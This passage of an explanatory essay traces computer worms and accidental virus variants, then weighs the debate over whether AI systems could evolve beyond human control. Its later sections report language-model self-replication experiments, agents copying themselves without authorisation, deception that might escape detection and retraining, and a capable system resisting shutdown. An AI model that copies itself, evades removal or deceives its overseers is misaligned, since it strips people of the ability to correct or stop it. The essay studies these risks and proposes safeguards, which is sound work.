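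Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also used Virus Bulletin's reports from February 1996 to March 2000 to measure how long 814 viruses lasted. Many vanished within two months. After that, the survivors died out at a steady rate, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infected documents or the start-up sectors of disks, and six to nine months for those that infected program files. The viruses lasted because people were slow to use the remedies, which anti-virus companies usually had on sale within days or weeks of the first report.

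### Worms that outlived their makers' interest

Conficker appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version, released at the end of December, could also spread on USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. To make Conficker harder to remove, its makers programmed it to turn off Windows updates and popular anti-virus products and to block access to security websites.

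The worm's makers lost control of it early. Infected machines checked 250 newly generated web addresses each day for instructions, and a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those addresses before the makers could use them. A later version raised the number to 50,000 a day and let infected machines update one another directly. In April 2009 the makers used that version to sell fake anti-virus software, which almost a million people bought. After that they seem to have left the worm alone.

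Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. SecurityWeek gives an estimate of almost nine million by January 2009, while CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* gives a figure of as many as 15 million. Defenders logged every machine that contacted the domains they had seized, but home computers often change their Internet address, so one machine can appear many times. The logs for 2009 alone contain 223 million different Internet addresses. Asghari and colleagues corrected for the repeats and found nearly a million machines still infected in 2014.

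In the median country of their study, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year, or by half about every 18 months. So people were cleaning or replacing machines faster than Conficker infected new ones, but only slightly. The threshold determines whether a worm dies out, but it is little help in predicting how soon. At that rate of decline, a million infected machines would take almost 30 years to fall to one.

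Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect, but that differences in technical development and use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries. Some Internet providers may have thought a worm that nobody controlled was too harmless to bother their customers about. In the CIO article *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said the remaining victims "might remain infected forever". Cleanup also tends to slow down over time, because attentive owners clean their machines first.

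*We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that when companies install network monitoring in factories and critical infrastructure for the first time in years, it is not uncommon for them to find between 10 and 70 different worms. The computers are too old for modern security software, and their owners can't switch them off because production depends on them. On such a network *d* is close to zero, so a worm can last there even if it barely spreads.

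An abandoned worm can also survive on USB drives. One version of PlugX, a spying program, copies itself onto them. In September 2023 the security company Sekoia took over the IP address that had once sent commands to this version, and between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses a day were still contacting it. A network clean-up can't reach an unplugged drive, which can reinfect a computer years later.

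The Mozi worm appeared in 2019 and infects routers, video recorders and similar devices. Its individual infections are short. In late 2023 somebody, either its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the worm from infected devices, and many people thought Mozi was finished. But in *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

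Half of the Mozi infections that Mohammed and colleagues observed lasted less than 10.5 hours, and the average was about two days. The number of infected devices therefore stays steady only if the worm makes several thousand new infections a day. Many of these are probably reinfections, since a device that recovers without being repaired is still vulnerable. The Morris worm also survived restarts by reinfecting machines. Mozi needs no central source, because every infected device holds a copy of the program and serves it to others.

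A small core of devices also holds its network together. Each device keeps a list of up to 128 others and drops those that stop answering, so the longest-lived devices end up on the most lists without anyone having to choose them. Only 83 devices, 0.02 per cent of the total, stayed active throughout the measurement, and 71 per cent of the others listed at least one of them at some point.

New infections also continue to appear. In September 2025 the number of infected sources at one Pakistani Internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old devices, since the worm had not changed. If so, a worm that nobody maintains can still spread when people install equipment with old flaws.

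### Worms that remove other worms

Two worms that need the same machines compete even if neither interferes with the other. Suppose a machine can carry only one of them, and *b*/*d*, the average number of successful attacks a copy makes in its lifetime when every target is healthy, is 5 for the first worm and 4 for the second. The first settles at 80 per cent of machines. With only 20 per cent left healthy, a copy of the second makes an average of 0.8 successful attacks, so the second worm dies out. It could survive if it used a different flaw or could share a machine, as the dozens of worms in old factory networks evidently do.

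Programmers have often written worms and viruses that remove their rivals. In the 1980s, the Den Zuk virus looked for an older virus, Brain, and overwrote it. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its unknown author also programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. Welchia was apparently meant to help, but its search for new machines flooded networks with traffic.

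In early 2004, Sven Jaschan, a German student, wrote the e-mail worm Netsky and had it remove two rival worms, Bagle and Mydoom. Bagle's creators responded with new versions of Bagle, and the two sides left insults for each other in their code.

Mirai infected home routers and cameras in 2016, and at its peak controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It shut down the remote-login programs it had entered through, which kept other attackers out, and it searched the device for rival malware and stopped it. Its creators used the devices to overwhelm websites with traffic and did not want to share them. The protection lasted only until the device restarted, which removed Mirai and brought the login programs back.

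These contests look like the ones in Tierra, where some programs exploited others and drove them to extinction. In Tierra, though, that ability arose from unplanned mutations. Jaschan and Mirai's creators knowingly wrote code against their competitors, so the rivalry is evidence about the programmers' aims.

### Disguise and revision

In 1991 Ray described worms and viruses as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". People in computer security often say that malware evolves, but they usually mean that it disguises itself or that somebody has revised it.

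Some viruses rewrite their own code whenever they copy themselves, so that scanners looking for a fixed sequence of bytes will miss them. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, call this cryptic variation, because the code looks different but does the same things. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares it to silent mutations, which alter a gene without altering its product. A change may help one copy evade a scanner, but if the virus rewrites its code anew each time, the offspring do not inherit that change and selection cannot preserve it.

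People have changed malware far more by revising it. Smith dated 8,530 malware families and major variants from 1986 to 2013. Viruses on floppy disks dominated until about 1996, when macro viruses, which are stored in documents, began to spread through Microsoft Office. The mix of malware types was most even between 2000 and 2002. By 2006, after Microsoft made Office ask users before running macros, macro viruses were no longer a major source of new malware. Worms declined from 2007 or 2008. Smith compares these changes to plant communities replacing one another after a disturbance.

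Selection operates in this history because some variants spread, others fail, and programmers copy what works. The first sample of Mozi that analysts examined, for example, contained parts of Gafgyt, an older program of the same kind. But the people who wrote new variants could see why the old ones had failed.

### Macro viruses that changed by accident

Researchers documented accidental variants in the 1990s, mostly among macro viruses, so Smith's further claim that people had designed every new variant found so far is too sweeping.

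A macro is a small program that automates tasks in an application such as Word. Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, explains that macro viruses could survive damage that would stop a virus in machine code because they often carried several copies of their spreading routine, along with comments and rarely used code. The NPAD virus had about 100 lines, roughly half of which played no part in its spread, and simple corruption produced virtually all of its more than 70 variants. Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, adds that many virus authors had set Word to skip any line it could not interpret. He attributes the repeated spreading routines to laziness rather than foresight.

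A bug made the Rapi virus lose some of its macros when a user saved a document in a particular way. The reduced virus still spread and soon lost more macros, until it reached a stable third form. Each form passed its own set of macros to its copies.

Anti-virus programs created new variants too. Bontchev describes how this happened with Dzt, a virus of two macros:

1. A virus called Concept infects a computer's copy of Word.
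2. Dzt arrives, and one of its macros overwrites a Concept macro of the same name.
3. An anti-virus program that knows Concept but not Dzt deletes everything with a Concept name, including that Dzt macro.
4. Dzt's other macro remains and can spread by itself.

Viruses could acquire code as well as lose it. Many copied their macros by name, so if another program's macro had replaced one of them under the same name, the virus copied that macro instead. Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, calls this mating when the other program is also a virus. He reports many viruses that had picked up part of ScanProt, Microsoft's tool against the Concept virus. *The Macro Virus infestation* reports that a trial version of Word 97 automatically translated the Wazzu virus into the new Word's language when somebody saved an infected document. The translated virus then spread around the world.

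These are cases of unplanned inheritance, so Ray's statement needs an exception. It is less clear that selection favoured the changes. Chess describes a hypothetical scanner that detects only one of Dzt's macros, which would give the one-macro form an advantage. Iliopoulos and colleagues report the best real case, in which random corruption altered a nonessential part of CIH, a Windows virus. The altered copy still spread but escaped most scanners. It must have had an advantage wherever those scanners were in use, although their paper gives no figures for how far it displaced the original. By their definition the change was only cosmetic, but it could still matter because it was heritable, unlike a disguise that is newly generated for each copy.

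None of these accidents built a complicated new ability step by step, as Avida's organisms did with logic functions. Most removed something or joined pieces that people had written. Chess expected deliberately written new viruses to remain more important than accidental ones. Microsoft later changed Office in ways that removed the conditions under which most of the accidents had occurred.

### Whether malware could evolve further

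In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no self-evolving malware apart from some failed attempts. They cite Spafford, who had reviewed viruses as a form of artificial life and found no evolution of function. He thought a virus able to evolve might have to be larger than the operating system it infected. Iliopoulos and colleagues disagreed, arguing that malware could avoid the brittleness of machine code by taking in whole working functions from the software around it. Such changes would more often be harmless, and a few might help.

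This is a theoretical argument, and its timescale looks optimistic. They compared computer viruses to a population of bacteria that evolved a new way of feeding after about 31,500 generations, and thought viruses could reach that number within weeks. That may be true while a worm still has many uninfected machines to spread to. Once the number of infections is steady, each infection leads to one new infection on average, and a generation lasts about as long as an infection. Mozi's infections lasted two days on average, and at that rate 31,500 generations would take more than 170 years.

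Mozi also gave little sign of changing by itself. Mohammed and colleagues unpacked 347 samples and sorted them by the text they contained. They found five variants, all still circulating, and no new ones appeared during the study. This method would miss a copying error that left the text intact, so the result is better evidence against new releases than against small mutations. One variant became more common from August 2025, spreading from the Pakistani networks where infections had jumped. There is no evidence that it copied itself better than the other four, and it may simply have reached the devices on those networks first.

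Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, a public library of code packages that programmers build into their own software. It stole programmers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages they maintained. It reached hundreds of packages in September and hundreds more in a second wave in November. The November version behaved differently because people had rewritten it. Neither wave is known to have produced a heritable change without human editing.

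## The dispute over what these replicators imply for AI systems

Worms spread despite people's efforts to delete them, but they hardly evolved. An AI system might one day spread that way and also evolve, as Tierra's programs did in a memory where nobody was trying to delete them. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, drawing part of their evidence from Tierra and Avida. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already argued against an earlier version of this warning, and Boudry answered the new one in the same journal in July. Both sides think that AI systems evolving outside human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that is and how much experiments like Ray's can show about systems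 that companies design, test and sell.

### Selfish behaviour that nobody breeds for

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made the earlier version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: companies produce many different systems, new versions resemble the ones they build on, and some versions spread further than others. He adds that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

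In this account, competition between companies selects which AI agents spread. For example, one company might order its agents never to break the law, while a rival orders its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they sometimes do better, and other companies copy them. After many rounds, most agents have weak constraints, although no company wanted AI in general to become less lawful. Hendrycks expects such changes to happen fast, because several generations of AI could pass within minutes.

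Müller and his co-authors divide such cases by who controls the copying. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, copying is out of human control and the environment does the selecting. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of their paper, lists existing kinds of breeding. For instance, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use evolutionary search to improve the instructions given to a language model. Müller and his co-authors think breeding is less likely than an ecosystem to end in catastrophe.

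They rely on digital evolution for the ecosystem scenario, citing Tierra's parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters and Avida's contests between hosts and parasites. They conclude that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation".

The experiments support some items on that list better than others. Parasites appeared quickly in Tierra and Stringmol, where one program's code could copy another program, and Koonin and his co-authors offer a general reason to expect them. Avida is weaker evidence for parasites because Zaman's team wrote the first one and the rule by which it infected hosts. Avida's best case of deception arose while Ofria was deleting fast copiers, so selfish copying alone did not produce it. It shows what selection can do when somebody removes the programs that fail a test, which matters for AI.

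### Danger without superior intelligence

Müller and his co-authors think AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence, whereas much of the debate about AI risk concerns systems that match or exceed it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites their example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more intelligent than itself. The Centre adds that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later take resources that people need to survive.

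The general point is sound. The Morris worm had practically no intelligence, yet it disabled machines by using up their processor time. But the rabies virus owes its ability to a long history of selection in mammals, and no AI system has a history like that. Boudry raised this objection when Müller and his co-authors asked whether the world was nearing a "Wuhan moment" for AI. He pointed out that the ancestors of the virus behind COVID-19 had spent hundreds of millions of years under selection for spreading between hosts. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how new diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. They think the same is true of evolving AI.

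The lack of generations of selection in the wild may matter less for AI systems' ability to manipulate people than for their ability to spread. Müller and his co-authors note that current language models can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention. The models learned to do this from human writing.

They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things. An AI system could pass on what it learned during its lifetime. It could also take working code from public libraries instead of waiting for a useful mutation, much as Iliopoulos and his co-authors suggested malware might do.

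### Why control of copying matters

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich say that Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense and then draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind.

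Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. Animals that regain control of their own breeding have gone feral, and AI systems would also go feral if they copied themselves without supervision. At present, people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, in their example, did not produce its successor by competing in the wild with other language models and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Boudry made the case to general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), writing that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

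A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI weapons in the same way. Boudry and Friederich claim only that a domesticated system's traits follow its breeders' wishes, and most companies, customers and regulators want AI that is helpful and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich also treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are small and nobody directs them. AI development differs in all these ways, since companies borrow one another's ideas, replace whole designs at once and try to predict what a change will do. They consider most computer viruses marginal cases too, because the viruses copy themselves without a source of variation.

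Borrowed code and planned changes are also two of the reasons Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve quickly. Boudry and Friederich agree about the process but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system that designed its own successors would be directing its evolution, so they see no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces. But a self-copying system that wrote improvements to its own copying would be harder to stop than one that relied on random errors, whether or not the process counted as Darwinian. Boudry and Friederich partly concede this when they say that, after a catastrophe, it would be little comfort that natural selection was not to blame.

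To answer Hendrycks on competition, they point to aviation and nuclear power, which became much safer although companies and states competed. An airline that neglects safety can lose its passengers or go bankrupt. They acknowledge that AI has far more uses, so regulators must anticipate far more kinds of failure, and that its makers understand its workings less well. They reply that for most of history breeders didn't understand the workings of what they bred either, and that this didn't make breeding blind. This ignorance did make breeding riskier, and they mention domesticated potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

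### Many breeders or none

Müller and his co-authors object that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public. Selection also happens at several stages, so a company may select for docility, a platform for engagement, and criminals for skill at attacks.

Boudry answers that these are all people making choices. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a common plan, and the crops were still domesticated. He also thinks that people's varied tastes make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, such as the selfish and domineering, just as people have bred many kinds of dogs. If criminals breed AI for attacks, he attributes the harm to their aims.

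He is right that a thousand breeders are not the same as none. But if a population also copies itself, the outcome depends much more on the balance between the two kinds of copying than on the number of breeders. Suppose that people make ten copies of an obedient model for every eight of a less obedient variant. While people do all the copying, the obedient model's share grows. If the variant also makes three copies of itself for every eight that people make of it, it leads by eleven to ten, although nobody prefers it. And if each self-made copy leaves more than one working successor on average, the variant multiplies regardless of what people prefer, as a worm does above the epidemic threshold.

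The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that improve their own code, is the clearest test of where current techniques fall. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on coding tasks. Because writing a new version is also a coding task, an agent that does better on the tests may also be better at writing the next version. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem.

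Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests whose results largely determine which agents produce offspring. One is SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix software bugs, and the other is Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, likewise notes that the developers set a weight that affects which agents become parents.

Boudry has the better case on this point. The Darwin Gödel Machine has an explicit fitness function, which makes it a breeder scenario. In one respect it is further from Tierra than Avida is, because Avida's organisms copy themselves whenever they can, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's algorithm selects which agents produce successors. Its novelty is that the agents write their own changes, which are far more likely to work than random mutations. A version that escaped its breeders would therefore already have a good source of variants.

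### Selecting for ability and testing from outside

The comparison with farm animals may also fail because developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, whereas farmers bred cattle and crops for milk or fruit, which did not help the animals or plants escape human control. Müller and his co-authors say that selecting for cognitive ability may end up "closing the very gap that enables human control".

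Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. People have selected them for playing strength for decades, and although they now beat every grandmaster, they have not become harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation must come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are a weak test, because they represent nothing outside the game. Boudry's two sources also leave out a third, a system's own inference that it must keep running to achieve some other aim. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence. Boudry finds it weak and speculative, and Boudry and Friederich leave it outside the scope of their paper, which is reasonable for a paper about evolution. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about breeding and still doubt that a very capable system would let people switch it off. Tierra and the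 worms don't help answer this question, because none of these programs could make predictions about their own survival.

Müller and his co-authors also worry that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, which can hide rare failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, an online reply that followed the exchange in PNAS, agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he argues that dogs became tame even though breeders knew nothing about genes and selected them for millennia by appearance and behaviour.

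The comparison is less reassuring when a system is used at large scale. If a system fails dangerously once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it happen. At a hundred million uses a day, the system would fail this way about a hundred times daily. A bad-tempered dog is a problem for its neighbours, and its owner can keep it from breeding, whereas a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy.

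### Whether language models deceive

In their April paper, Müller and his co-authors wrote that AI systems already show "deceptive competence". Boudry complained that they gave no reference for this, and argued that language models only appear to deceive. In his view, the models learn from text by people, who often lie, so they produce deceitful text when continuing a story about a treacherous machine, just as they produce declarations of love when continuing a romance.

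Müller and his co-authors replied that the origin of deception matters little. Whether it evolved or came from training, deception gives a system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain the ability to copy itself with heritable variation. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that deception needs a beneficiary. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but its genes spread because birds are fooled. He says a language model has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

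That last claim seems to conflict with his earlier argument. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry wrote that deception lowers an AI system's fitness because companies respond to it by retraining the model. If so, a model's future does depend on whether people notice its deception, and the models that escape retraining may include some whose deception went undetected. Ofria's organisms spread in the same way, without any motive to deceive.

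The same case is relevant to another argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI system that understood its situation might pretend to be docile, but they object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection holds for intentional deception but not for functional deception.

Deceptive traits could spread among AI models by escaping detection, but nobody seems to have shown that one became more common from one model to the next for this reason. Ofria's organisms reproduced for many generations under the same test, while companies have released few generations of large models and have changed their tests along the way. Boudry is right to ask for evidence of this selection before anyone calls the behaviour evolved, though, as he admits, the mere appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

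### Does the record of malware reassure?

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but he expects some to go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He does not expect this to be the end of the world. Computer viruses are the closest thing to feral AI so far, and decades of conflict between virus writers and defenders have produced no true catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that well-behaved AI systems could help hunt the feral ones.

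The record of malware is weaker evidence than this suggests, because worms and viruses have hardly evolved by themselves. The record shows how defenders fare against programs that other people revise by hand. A replicator that evolves on a real network while people try to find and remove it would be new.

Parasites that destroy their hosts are also rare partly because they often don't survive to be counted. When a parasite eliminates its only host, both disappear, as happened in many Stringmol runs. Unlike Stringmol's copiers, though, people who defend computers can see an attack coming and repair the flaw.

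With so little direct evidence, the two sides also argue about what to do in the meantime. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the damage may be serious or irreversible. They would plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that avoiding a technology also does harm, and he blames exaggerated caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. He allows that a narrower principle, reserved for irreversible catastrophes, might be defensible.

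### Language models that copy themselves

Imp copied itself with one instruction. A language model that copies itself has to find its own files, move them and start them running somewhere, which it can do only as part of an agent, a program that lets the model issue commands to a computer. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes one of the first tests of this ability. It counts a trial as successful if the running system created a separate AI with the same functionality that kept running afterwards. People could give the initial instruction but not help after that. Some trials took more than 30 steps of planning and action.

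The same group then ran hundreds of trials on 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and could run on a personal computer. Models that were more capable overall tended to be better at copying themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done related tests on their own models, o3-mini and Gemini, and concluded that the risk was minimal.

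Eleven of the 32 systems could replicate themselves, but that figure does not measure how often an attempt succeeds. Under the 2024 definition, one working copy counts as success, so a trial can succeed without showing that the copy could copy itself. The trials also do not test whether copies would survive once people started looking for them.

A newer study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), tested whether models could spread across cheap connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. The tests were easier than the real task because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's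 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Müller and his co-authors also cite research in which language models copied themselves to other machines without authorisation. In April they accepted that no known agent was capable of full self-replication, but in July they wrote that current systems had "already achieved self-replication". The two statements are compatible if full self-replication includes self-maintenance, which, according to their April paper, people still provide.

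None of these results is an example of evolution. In the 2024 test, a person told the system to copy itself. Müller and his co-authors cite the 2025 study for copying "without explicit prompting", but a system that copies itself as a step towards another task has still not been selected for copying. Its ability to copy itself came from training in general skills such as programming. Faithful copies of a model's files are also identical, so even a thousand of them would have no differences for selection to act on. Müller and his co-authors acknowledge that self-copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible.

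Showing that such a transition had happened would require evidence that the copies differed in ways their offspring inherited and, as Cadotte points out, that those differences affected which lineages left descendants. A growing number of copies would not be enough. As of early December 2026, no known population of AI systems outside human control meets this standard.

### Tierra's conditions, one by one

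Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, states that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution, because people copy them, they vary, and some variants attract more use. That is true of Lewontin's conditions, and it is equally true of dogs and web browsers. Tierra's parasites needed more than that. Four features of Ray's soup did most of the work, and AI systems in use today share them only in part:

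| Condition | Tierra | Deployed AI systems, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying by the program itself | Holds: copying was all the ancestor did | Mostly fails: files are cheap to copy, but running them takes costly hardware, and people do nearly all the copying |
| Heritable variation | Holds: random errors passed to offspring | Holds among versions that people make, but not among exact copies of one model |
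| Scarcity | Holds: in a full memory, each birth required a death | Holds: chips, money and users are limited, though people decide how to share them out |
| No outside selector | Holds: nobody scored the programs | Fails: companies, customers and regulators decide which systems to keep |

Copying an AI model takes far more resources than copying a Tierra program. Tierra's ancestor takes up 50 bytes, and on Ray's laptop it needed about a quarter of a second to copy itself. A model with 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 28 billion bytes, or 560 million times as much. Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on cheap devices might double in number only every few days. If a generation took three days, 1,000 generations would take about eight years, much slower than the several generations within minutes that Hendrycks describes. But an AI replicator might not need 1,000 generations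 if it could write useful changes instead of relying on errors to produce them.

Heritable variation is probably the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes a recent agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. If such an agent copied itself along with its revisions, the copies would differ and their offspring would inherit the differences, even if the underlying model never changed.

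Computing resources are already scarce, but people decide which programs get them. When a company runs short of chips, somebody chooses which model to withdraw, and an obedient model that customers like is more likely to be kept. Scarcity would favour programs that seize resources only if they could get those resources without anyone's approval.

Tierra's relevance to AI systems therefore depends mostly on whether the outside selector remains. While it does, Tierra is a poor guide to how AI systems will change, and animal breeding is a better one. If the selector disappeared for some group of self-copying agents, Tierra would become much more relevant, at least as evidence that parasites and evasion can arise without anyone planning them. It would still not predict their forms, because those depended on details of Ray's design, such as the rule that let a program run its neighbour's code.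 AI agents that follow instructions in text written by other agents have a similar feature, so their designers have a reason to limit which instructions an agent will accept.

The two scenarios are hard to use in regulation unless inspectors can tell them apart. Rana and Singh propose checking an AI system and the software around it for five properties:

1. It can create new instances of itself.
2. Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
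3. It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging.
4. Something selects among the variants.
5. It has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

They would then set firm limits. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and people would have to be able to revoke each variant. Their fourth property needs narrowing, because it covers rewards, benchmarks and market performance as well as survival and evasion, so nearly every commercial system would have it. It therefore combines selection by people with selection by survival, although the dispute is about the difference between them. The limits are also rules about conduct rather than measured thresholds. A threshold could be set on the average number of working successors that an unauthorised copy leaves before somebody removes it.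 If that average is below one, each line of copies dies out unless it evolves or new ones keep escaping.

Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records, much as Ray did in Tierra. These would show which version each set of prompts, memories and model changes came from. Without them, investigators who found an AI agent evading removal would struggle to tell whether a person had written the evasion, the agent had worked it out, or selection had favoured it.
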